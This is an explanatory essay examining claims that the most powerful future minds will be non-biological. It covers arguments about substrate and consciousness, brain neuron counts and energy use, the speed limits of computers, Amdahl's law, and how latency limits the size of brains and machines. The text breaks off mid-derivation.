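# Will the most powerful minds be unlike human brains, and can anyone say when?

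## What does the claim say about direction, and what about dates?

Some physicists, astronomers and philosophers regard the human brain, which evolved and is made of living cells, as an early kind of intelligence. They expect the most powerful minds eventually to run in other materials and work in other ways. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) thinks that experts disagree about this less than it seems, because they differ about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". On his account, few of them doubt that machines will surpass more and more human abilities, but they disagree about whether it will take decades or centuries. That difference hardly matters to a cosmologist, because the Earth has billions of years ahead of it and a thousand years is a millionth of a billion.

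In *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019), the physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek reaches a similar position from the premise that mind emerges from matter. He concludes that natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence" and that an engineered entity could do anything a person can. On timing, he expects a long period in which several kinds of intelligence coexist.

The direction and the date need different evidence. An undated prediction cannot fail in any particular year, which makes it comfortable to believe, and "few doubt" is only a report of opinion. Support for the direction has to come from reasons about physics, intelligence, and what people will choose to make, and those reasons give little help with the date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) acknowledged this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, even while attempting an estimate. He wrote that studies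 of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and even then not when.

### Five premises

Rees and Wilczek compress a longer argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Minds depend on what matter does, not on living tissue.
2. Other materials allow more speed, size and memory than a brain has.
3. This extra capacity brings greater ability.
4. The resulting minds differ from ours.
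5. Someone builds such minds, and they last.

A mind's substrate is the physical material in which it runs, such as living neurons or silicon circuits. Intelligence here means the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that the neuroscientist Anil Seth borrows from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. By this definition, intelligence depends on what a system can do. An artificial mind is a system made by people or machines that can pursue goals across many kinds of task, whether or not it is conscious.

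Superintelligence is a more demanding term, which Bostrom uses for an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. His definition allows any substrate, such as a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and doesn't specify whether the intellect must be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they perform much worse than one person in many fields, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

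The five premises belong to different subjects, so evidence for one does little to support the others, and the doubts add up. Physics, for example, bears on speed and size but hardly at all on whether anyone will pay for the result. A reader who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of about 60%. Rees argues mainly about capacity. He says that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, which may already be near those limits, and that silicon computers escape them. He then moves straight to minds whose insights are as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse, which assumes that greater capacity brings greater ability.

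### Unlike a brain in what respect, and by which event?

"Unlike a human brain" can refer to a mind's material, its organisation, or its thought and motives. A mind may differ from ours in one of these respects but not the others. A brain emulation, for example, is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. A successful emulation of a retired schoolteacher would run in silicon but keep her habits of thought and care about her grandchildren. Conversely, engineers might grow ordinary neurons and wire them in a way that no animal's brain has ever been wired.

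Brains and most computers are already organised differently. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Wilczek contrasts brains, in which many noisy analogue units fire at once, with most computers, which run much faster digital units one step after another. He adds that the contrast is blurring, since engineers now build neural networks in silicon. Similar output also does not guarantee similar workings. Seth accepts that large language models can mimic aspects of language, but he thinks their inner workings are only a caricature of what goes on in a person who speaks.

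The claim that the most powerful minds will have different motives from ours is much stronger than the claim that they will be made of different material, and writers sometimes treat the two as one. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio predict that any intelligence astronomers detect will not be organic, and that we will be unable to fathom its motives or intentions. The second prediction does not follow from the first, as the schoolteacher shows. It needs a separate argument about how minds change when they no longer descend from animals by natural selection.

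Dates are similarly ambiguous. A forecaster who names a year for the arrival of powerful artificial minds may mean the year when machines match people at most intellectual work. When Rees writes that AI will "utterly" swamp the amount and intensity of human thinking, he means that artificial minds will do most of the world's thinking. Someone thinking about the far future may mean minds that approach the limits of physics, such as the maximum amount of information that a given volume and energy can hold.

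These events could happen at very different times. Machines might match people at most intellectual work, yet people might still do most of it because the machines cost too much or were tightly restricted. Machines might also do most of the world's thinking, measured by volume, while still failing at some things that people find easy. Neither event would bring minds anywhere near the physical limits. Someone can therefore be confident that minds will eventually approach those limits and still have no opinion about the next thirty years.

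### From matter to mind

The other claims rely on the premise that minds depend on what matter does, because if only living tissue can think, the speed of silicon is irrelevant. Wilczek argued for this premise in the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, and Morris quotes and condenses the argument in *Frank Wilczek’s simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*. It has four steps: mind emerges from matter; matter is what physicists say it is; therefore, mind emerges from physical processes that we understand and can reproduce artificially; therefore, natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

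Wilczek's first step relies on what the biologist Francis Crick called the "Astonishing Hypothesis", that the mind is no more than the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules. He says that neuroscience rests on this hypothesis and that nobody has ever found a power of mind separate from physical events in an organism. That is good evidence, but the research is unfinished. Wilczek has conceded elsewhere that neuroscientists have molecular explanations for parts of perception but not yet for memory, emotion and creative thought, though no "show-stoppers", as he calls them, have turned up so far.

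Wilczek supports the next step with the success of physics. Physicists do not know everything about matter, but he argues that the laws they have account for all observations, and experimenters have tested those laws in conditions far more extreme than the mild temperatures and densities inside a skull. If so, nothing a brain does should require undiscovered physics.

The phrase "that we understand and can reproduce" is a problem. Physicists understand the laws that govern the atoms in a brain, but nobody understands how eighty-odd billion neurons obeying those laws produce a proof or a joke, and knowing the laws does not give us the design. Wilczek acknowledges this. He calls replicating a brain's function "very much a thought experiment" and says that it is not practical, so he defends only the possibility in principle. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page on the website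 If Anyone Builds It, argues similarly that brains produce intelligence, so physics allows it, and engineers can therefore probably build something else that produces it. The page presents this as one of many similar guesses across the sciences that later work has borne out, which is a reason for confidence but not proof.

Wilczek's conclusion also does not establish the premise it is meant to support. "Artificial" only means that someone made the thing. If only living tissue could think, engineers who grew a working brain in a vat would still have made an artificial intelligence. Wilczek would be right, even though silicon could not think. His argument makes it very likely that people could in principle build something with all the abilities of a human being, but it does not settle which materials would work. Other materials would work only if they could share the features of a brain that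 matter to intelligence, and critics have more to say on that point.

### Who denies consciousness, and who denies ability?

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, accepts that minds come from matter but denies that running a program is ever enough to make one. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for identifying the symbols by shape and handing out others in response. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's to people outside, yet he still does not understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

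Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing.

Whoever is right in that exchange, Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He says that a system, such as his desk adding machine, can have human capacities in some field with no understanding at all. His argument is evidence neither for nor against machine ability, since he assumes the perfect answers and gives no evidence that any program could produce them. He also thinks that a machine made of any material could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

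The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that computers can match every human ability. His best-known argument starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable, and he showed how to construct one. Penrose argues that a computer confined to those rules will never derive the statement, but a mathematician who understands the construction can see that it is true. Since this holds for any such set of rules, he concludes that mathematical insight cannot consist in following rules and that no computer will fully reproduce it.

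The standard reply to Penrose is that mathematicians see less than he supposes. Gödel's statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can work that out too. A person can often tell that a simple set of rules is consistent, but no one could check this for rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, who makes mistakes anyway. The only remaining difference is that people are confident the rules are consistent, and that confidence may not be justified.

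Penrose needs support from physics, because the known laws seem to contain nothing that a computer could not at least approximate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has suggested that brains exploit quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Bostrom calls the suggestion implausible but does not go into the controversy, so he has not refuted it. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough for Penrose anyway, because a quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a conventional one, but none that a conventional one could not solve given enough time. He therefore has to reject Wilczek's second step and suppose that some undiscovered, non-computable process occurs in the brain. If he were right, engineers might one day build devices that use the same process. His argument applies only to computers, so it would not rule out a mind in some other non-living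 material.

Seth's position is the hardest to classify, because he makes one claim about consciousness and raises a more tentative one about ability. The first is biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He contrasts it with computational functionalism, the view that some kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. Defenders of silicon minds often imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. The person's behaviour would never change. These defenders argue that it would be odd if the person's consciousness faded during the process, so the material seems to make no difference.

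Seth doubts that anyone could make the replacement parts. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical messengers, diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their firing both sends a signal and maintains the cell. Brains evolved without the separation between software and hardware that computer engineers deliberately maintain, using energy for constant error correction. If the replacement parts would inevitably behave differently, the thought experiment gives us no reason to think that consciousness would survive the change.

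These difficulties count most heavily against brain emulation, which would copy a brain cell by cell, and less against an artificial mind built to some other plan. Computers play chess without reproducing a chess player's neurons, as Seth agrees. He writes that because intelligence is broadly about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as actual intelligence.

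Searle and Seth both point out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a participant replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition is an open question. Ability looks much more like addition, because whether a proof is correct or a plan works doesn't depend on what produced it.

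Seth goes further, though more tentatively, in suggesting that some patterns of organisation that matter for intelligence might never be adequately simulated in silicon. Certain forms of intelligence would then be limited to living things, which would directly weaken the premise. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If engineers can give those properties to something nonliving, the intelligence that depends on them should be possible there too. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as one reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on which substrates can support consciousness.

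Seth allows that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If it were necessary, and if only living things had it, machines that were not alive would lack those forms of intelligence. But Seth also thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence without consciousness, and consciousness without intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, treats whether AI will surpass people at every task and whether it will ever "truly think" as logically distinct questions, so one could answer yes to either and no to the other.

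The claim about direction depends only on ability, and the premise about ability holds up fairly well. Penrose is the one critic who denies outright that computers can match people, and his argument relies on unknown physics. To overturn the premise, someone would have to find an intellectual task that people can perform but that nothing non-living could, for biological reasons. Seth's examples suggest where such a task might be found.

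Consciousness still matters to how we should feel about the outcome. Rees and Livio argue in Scientific American that if the machines of the far future have no inner life, a future in which they have replaced us "would seem rather bleak", but if they are conscious, we should welcome it. Rees was more relaxed in his 2015 essay, where he wrote that we would have no more reason to dismiss capable robots as zombies than to dismiss other people.

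### The brain in figures

To judge whether other materials can outperform living tissue, we need to know how well living tissue performs. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual count of 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this widely used total to a study of only four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the 95 per cent margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the true average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study by the same method, on five elderly women, suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. This uncertainty matters little for comparisons with machines, because the top of the combined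 range is only 1.6 times the bottom, while the comparisons that interest Rees and Wilczek involve many factors of ten.

All this tissue runs on about 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, according to a passage by Bostrom in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Typical rates are lower, and in 1998 he assumed an average of about 100 signals a second at each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The fibres that link neurons carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, according to *Scales*, a book chapter on emulated brains, so the usual figure of 120 applies only to the fastest fibres.

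## How much faster could an artificial mind think?

A modern processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom compares this with a neuron's peak rate of 200 a second and finds the processor ten million times faster. If thought sped up by the same factor, an artificial mind would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

Bostrom does not draw that conclusion, and the ratio does not support it. The ratio compares components, and a neuron does more in one event than a transistor, which only switches on or off. Before it fires, a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses that differ in strength and timing. A computer needs many switching events to imitate that, which reduces its speed advantage.

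The economist Robin Hanson attempts the correction for brain emulations in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* (2016). He estimates that a real neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. The speed-up then depends on how many circuit cycles it takes to compute one firing. If 10,000 were enough, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap, because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, but nobody has written the one an emulation would need. His estimate also assumes the fastest switches known. On an ordinary 2 GHz processor, 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, which reduces the speed-up to about 4,000 times.

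Hanson's calculation also assumes enough circuits to compute all the neurons at once. A single 2 GHz processor that spent just one cycle on each of 86 billion neurons would need 43 seconds to update them all, while a brain does so in a few hundredths of a second. The processor would therefore be about two thousand times slower than a brain, even though it is ten million times faster than a single neuron.

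### The hundred-step argument

Brains make up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, regarded the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" in intelligent activity as the most obvious constraint on theories of thinking. People recognise a face or understand a sentence in a second or less. Neurons need roughly 5 to 20 milliseconds for each step, so only 50 to 200 steps in a row fit into a second. Bostrom puts the maximum at not much more than a hundred and thinks a few dozen may be more accurate.

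Recognising a face must therefore take a short series of steps with an enormous amount of work done at each one, unlike most computer programs, which are long series of small operations. A machine with as much parallel hardware as a brain could run through the same hundred steps far sooner. At Hanson's 10,000 fast cycles per step, it would finish in about 1.5 microseconds. A machine with less hardware would have to do some of the parallel work in turns, and could lose the whole advantage.

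More hardware does not help with every problem. Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), contrasts adding up a list of numbers with predicting the motion of three bodies that attract one another. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to sum 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Predicting the motion of the three bodies cannot be sped up this way, because each position depends on the positions just before it. Sandberg calls the longest chain of steps that depend on one another the "critical path", and a job cannot finish faster than this chain allows, however many processors it uses.

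On long sequential calculations, a factor of ten million may be too low. A person who did one step of arithmetic every second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to do a billion steps. A 2 GHz processor that did one step per cycle would need half a second. As Bostrom points out, many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel. A mind that combined brain-like pattern recognition with fast sequential processing would therefore have an advantage on many tasks, even if it recognised faces no faster than we do.

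A better method can also reach the same answer in fewer steps. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a production-planning benchmark on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

### How fast do current models work?

Large language models usually write pieces of text, called tokens, one at a time, though they do a great deal of parallel work for each one. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. The table converts speeds from Artificial Analysis's *LLM Leaderboard*, as it stood in autumn 2026, into multiples of human speaking speed. The score is Artificial Analysis's own index of ability.

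| Model and setting | Score | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Wait before output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 25 | 104 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 29 | 644 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 24 | 237 seconds |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | 681 | 204 | 2 seconds |
| Celeris-1 | none listed | 1,663 | 499 | 0.5 seconds |

The most capable models write about 25 times faster than people talk and about 15 to 18 times faster than they read. Much faster models exist, but one of them, K2 Horizon, scores less than a third as high as the leaders.

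Even a factor of 25 overstates the speed of the leading models, which work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting takes almost 11 minutes to produce a reply of about 500 tokens, and nearly all of that time passes before the reply begins. That comes to about 35 words a minute, a quarter of the speed of speech. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people could answer the same questions as well without stopping to think.

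Typical language models from outside China averaged 51 tokens a second in December 2025 and 113 in August 2026, according to a Chinese government research institute cited in IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026). To produce each token, a chip spends most of the time fetching all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory, so transistor speed is not what limits these models. Amazon therefore built a chip that holds the weights in faster memory on the chip itself. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's claim that its programming model Ergo writes up to 2,200 tokens a second with the new chip, compared with just over 400 without it.

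Writing speed is a poor guide to how quickly a model finishes a job. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scores 72.6 per cent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. Astra could produce 140,000 words in 40 minutes if it wrote without interruption at 79 tokens a second. On the questions and work tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the quickest model takes 0.6 minutes per task, but that figure is tokens divided by writing speed, so it leaves out time spent waiting for other programs.

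Amazon says teams of AI agents took about a week to do chip-design work that had taken its engineers months. If "months" means three, the agents were about 13 times faster, but some of that gain came from running hundreds of experiments in parallel rather than from quicker thinking. Although Amazon is describing its own product, a speedup of tens of times is still more believable for present systems than one of millions.

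### How fast could switches become?

Present systems are a long way from the physical limits. Sandberg (1999) reported in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that ordinary circuits switched in nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and that one type of transistor had switched in 7.8 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). He estimated that any device made of molecules could make at most about 10^15 transitions a second. Faster transitions involve more energy, and above that rate the energy exceeds the strength of the chemical bonds, so the device starts to break up.

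A rough check supports his figure. Light that oscillates 10^15 times a second is ultraviolet, and each photon carries about 6.6 × 10^-19 joules, slightly more than the 6 × 10^-19 joules Sandberg gives for the strength of a bond in diamond.

In 2018 Sandberg estimated that computers were about 100,000 times slower than this molecular ceiling allows. The individual switches in the fastest circuits in Hanson's chapter are only about 1,500 times slower. Whole processors are slower than their switches because signals pass through many switches in each cycle and running everything at full speed would produce too much heat. Very fast processors would also have to be tiny, because light travels only 300 nanometres in the time one transition takes at the ceiling.

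Computers faster than molecular ones are speculative. Reactions inside atomic nuclei take about 4 × 10^-24 seconds, so a computer made of nuclear matter might switch 250 million times faster than a molecular one. Sandberg's 1999 paper leaves open whether matter that dense can form the stable structures a computer would need. The argument here doesn't depend on nuclear computers, because the molecular ceiling is already five trillion times the top firing rate of a neuron. That leaves room for a mind thousands or even millions of times faster than ours, even after a generous allowance for the extra work each neural event represents.

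### Waiting for the rest of the world

Fast thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much this matters. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and that a share f of it can go n times faster. The fast share now takes f/n, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/n, so the speed-up for the whole job is

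S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

As n grows, f/n shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f) but never reaches it. Amdahl used n for the number of processors in a computer. The same algebra holds when n is the speed of a mind and 1 − f is the share of the work that has to wait for something else.

Suppose a ten-year project to develop a drug involves nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments and other people. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would finish the thinking in less than five minutes. The project would still take about a year, making it just under ten times faster. With a mind only a hundred times faster than a person, the project would be 9.2 times faster.

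| Share of the work that must wait | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Sotala takes a good reply to Amdahl from the computer scientist John Gustafson. People with more computing power usually take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner, and the part that can speed up grows while the rest stays about the same. A fast mind could likewise spend the year of waiting on analysing every result in more depth, or on designing trials that would answer more questions at once. It might also shorten the wait, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations. The share of the work that has to wait is therefore not fixed, although a fast mind could not speed up a trial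 that has to follow patients for five years.

The same limit applies to what Sotala calls a "speed explosion", in which artificial researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into four years. But someone has to manufacture the computers. If that took three months each time, ten generations would need at least two and a half years for manufacturing alone, however fast the designers thought.

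Sandberg gives several reasons why the outside world is hard to speed up. One is that fast sensors need strong signals, which are not always available. A camera that takes a thousand times more pictures a second collects a thousandth of the light in each. Photons arrive at random, and the uncertainty in a count of N photons is about √N, so a pixel's count of 10,000 photons is uncertain by 1 per cent, while a count of ten is uncertain by 32 per cent.

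Machines that move things are also slow, and larger ones respond more slowly. If a robot arm takes a tenth of a second to respond, a 2 GHz processor runs through 200 million cycles in that time. Smaller bodies would shorten the delay. Hanson calculates that an emulated person running at a thousand times human speed would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall.

Often the computer is no longer the slow part. An airbag controller has to decide whether to inflate the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s. Later computers have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. When a decision depends on information that hasn't arrived yet, a faster mind can act earlier only by relying on less evidence, which adds risk.

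Human oversight is the other major source of delay, because people need time to understand a situation and weigh what is right. In Sandberg's example of a drone pilot, faster systems make the human the slowest part, but the pilot is still morally responsible for what happens and is also blamed for slow performance. Operators who compete on speed have a reason to take people out of such decisions. In financial markets, trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, and human traders could not keep up. Exchanges now use automatic circuit-breakers to halt trading, but these respond only to events that someone described in advance.

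People can partly choose how much of the work waits for them. A laboratory that requires human approval at every stage will gain little from a mind a million times faster than its staff. It would gain more by dropping the requirement, but it would lose control over events that move too fast for anyone to follow.

### The price of speed

How fast minds run would also depend on what speed costs. Hanson imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", and argues that the hardware cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. This is because brains do so much in parallel. A circuit that can imitate a neuron at a thousand times its natural speed can also take turns imitating a thousand neurons at their natural speed. Running an em twice as fast therefore takes about twice as many circuits and costs about twice as much.

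Hanson uses the term "top cheap" for the highest speed at which this rule still nearly holds. Above that speed, cost rises faster than speed. Scarce energy or cooling would lower the top cheap speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains why slowing a mind down eventually saves little. An em at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory to store its brain, so at very low speeds memory becomes the main expense.

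Between those extremes, Hanson expects ems to run at whatever speed their work justifies, typically a thousand times faster than a person. Managers and programmers run fast because a fast em can coordinate more tasks, and retired ems run slowly because it is cheap. He does not think that running ems faster would do much for economic growth, probably because the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed. One mind at a thousand times human speed costs as much as a thousand minds at human speed and does the same amount of thinking. The fast mind is worth more only when the work has to happen in sequence or the result is needed early.

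All of this comes from a scenario that assumes cheap emulations, and its assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed is open to doubt. That assumption depends on a brain's work dividing neatly among ever more circuits. Raising the clock speed instead usually uses more energy per operation.

Current prices fit Hanson's rule over a small range. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells a fast mode for its model Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price per token, though Anthropic's price may not match its costs. Larger gains look more expensive. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a test in which a single agent reached that speed on a rack of Nvidia processors. Artificial Analysis lists a version of the same model at 176 tokens per second in ordinary service, where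 many customers share the hardware. A customer who had to rent the whole rack to run the model about five times faster would pay far more than five times as much.

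## How large could a single mind become?

A mind can also gain capacity by growing larger, which makes room for more components and memory. But its parts are then further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. This delay, or latency, limits both brains and computers, but it becomes a problem for brains at a much smaller size.

### What stops brains from growing?

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of the energy a resting adult burns, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In newborns the share is 65 per cent. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* concludes that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so a brain with twice as many would need about twice as much energy. A bigger head also makes birth more difficult.

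Neither energy supply nor heat looks like a decisive limit on brain size. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more fuel and carry away more heat. He cites an analysis by Cochrane and colleagues suggesting that the brain could grow to at least ten times its present size before heat and energy alone stopped it. He also thinks adult brains could become larger without any radical change in how babies develop.

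Wiring is a harder problem. If every unit in a brain had its own line to every other, U units would need U(U − 1) lines, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains avoid this by connecting neurons mostly to their neighbours, but the long-distance wiring still grows faster than the rest of the brain. Hofman reports that white matter, the tissue made of long-distance fibres, fills 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. He predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of ours. Despite this extra wiring, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compares primates whose brains differ in size by a factor of 350, finds that connectedness falls as brains grow, especially over long distances.

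Signals also have to travel further in a larger brain. They move faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide, which fills sixteen times as much space. The extra bulk pushes neurons further apart, which cancels some of the gain in speed.

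Thinner axons would let neurons pack more tightly, but axons can't become much thinner without producing false signals. An axon passes a signal along by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat makes these channels open at random. One stray opening makes no difference in an axon of ordinary width, but in a very thin one it can change the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels and start a false signal.

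Faisal, White and Laughlin simulated this process in 2005. They found that false signals occurred more than once every 50 seconds when the axon's diameter fell to a critical value between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. The brain's thinnest axons are already about that size. Stiffer valves would flicker less, but neurons would need more energy to open them.

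### Are human brains near their limits?

The models that Hofman reviews give some support to Rees's suggestion that brains may already be near their limits. Cochrane and colleagues estimated that the human brain processes information 20 to 30 per cent more slowly than the best possible brain of its type, which would have about twice the volume. In Hofman's own model, processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times our present volume. Beyond that size the cortex and its wiring crowd out the rest of the brain, and at 8,750 cubic centimetres they would fill it entirely.

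These models extrapolate from living primates and assume that the brain's design stays the same. Hofman also infers the peak in processing power indirectly, placing it at the brain size where the parts outside the cortex reach their greatest volume.

Brain designs can change, however, and a biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that a human mind was impossible. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly grow. According to a calculation in Scientific American, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold 100 billion neurons, roughly the number in a 1.4-kilogram human brain.

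A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, so size alone is not the obstacle to a larger mind. But most of a large brain's neurons may be outside the regions that support reasoning. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a region best known for helping to control movement. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only about a third as many neurons, 5.6 billion.

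Researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons whales have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion, more than any other mammal yet studied and more than twice our 16 billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* contrasts this with a prediction of only about 3 billion, based on counts from the whales' hoofed relatives by a different method. If the higher figure is right, living tissue can support more than twice as many cortical neurons as we have, and either these whales are much cleverer than they seem or the number of neurons is a poor guide to ability. If the lower figure is right, pilot whales are like elephants, which have larger brains than ours but fewer cortical neurons.

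Rees is therefore probably right about brains built like ours, because enlarging them would bring modest gains at best. The argument that no arrangement of neurons could do better is weaker. Simon Laughlin, one of the researchers who simulated the thin axons, told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns. Engineers who grew neural tissue outside a body could ignore the birth canal and plan the wiring from scratch, but the axons would still be slow and noisy.

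### Ten milliseconds there and back

Bostrom isolates the effect of slow axons in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces. He considers a system in which a signal can travel between any two parts and back in less than 10 milliseconds, which allows 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres a second, the speed of the fastest nerve fibres, a signal covers 0.6 metres in that time. The system must therefore fit in a sphere with a radius of 0.3 metres, whose volume is

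(4/3)πr³ = (4/3)π × 0.3³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres

That is enough room for about 80 human brains. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, a little wider than the dwarf planet Ceres. A signal has to travel at 210,000 kilometres a second to cross it in 5 milliseconds. That is 70 per cent of the speed of light in empty space and close to the speed of light in glass fibre. At the full speed of light, the volume would be 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres, almost three times as large.

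Either way, the machine can have about five billion billion times the brain's volume. Its signals travel nearly two million times faster, so its radius can be larger by the same factor, and volume grows with the cube of the radius.

The biological figure is generous. Hofman writes that the fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to cross the cortex. If a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cross the roughly 15 centimetres of a human brain, it travels at 30 metres a second, and the same calculation allows a volume of only 1.8 litres. Our brains occupy about 1.4 litres, so by this test they have little room to grow. But Bostrom chose the 10-millisecond limit, and a brain that could tolerate 20 milliseconds could be eight times as large.

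### Size against speed

How much latency a system can tolerate depends on how fast its parts work. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* therefore compares latency with cycle time, the time a component needs for one step. Signals between parts take from a tenth of a cycle to ten cycles in a brain, and about a third of a cycle in a microprocessor. When signals take many cycles, each part has to wait for the others or continue with old information.

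Suppose that a signal must cross the whole system within one cycle, which lasts a time t. The longest path through a sphere of radius R is its diameter, 2R, and light covers that distance in 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. This time must be no longer than t, so

R ≤ ct/2

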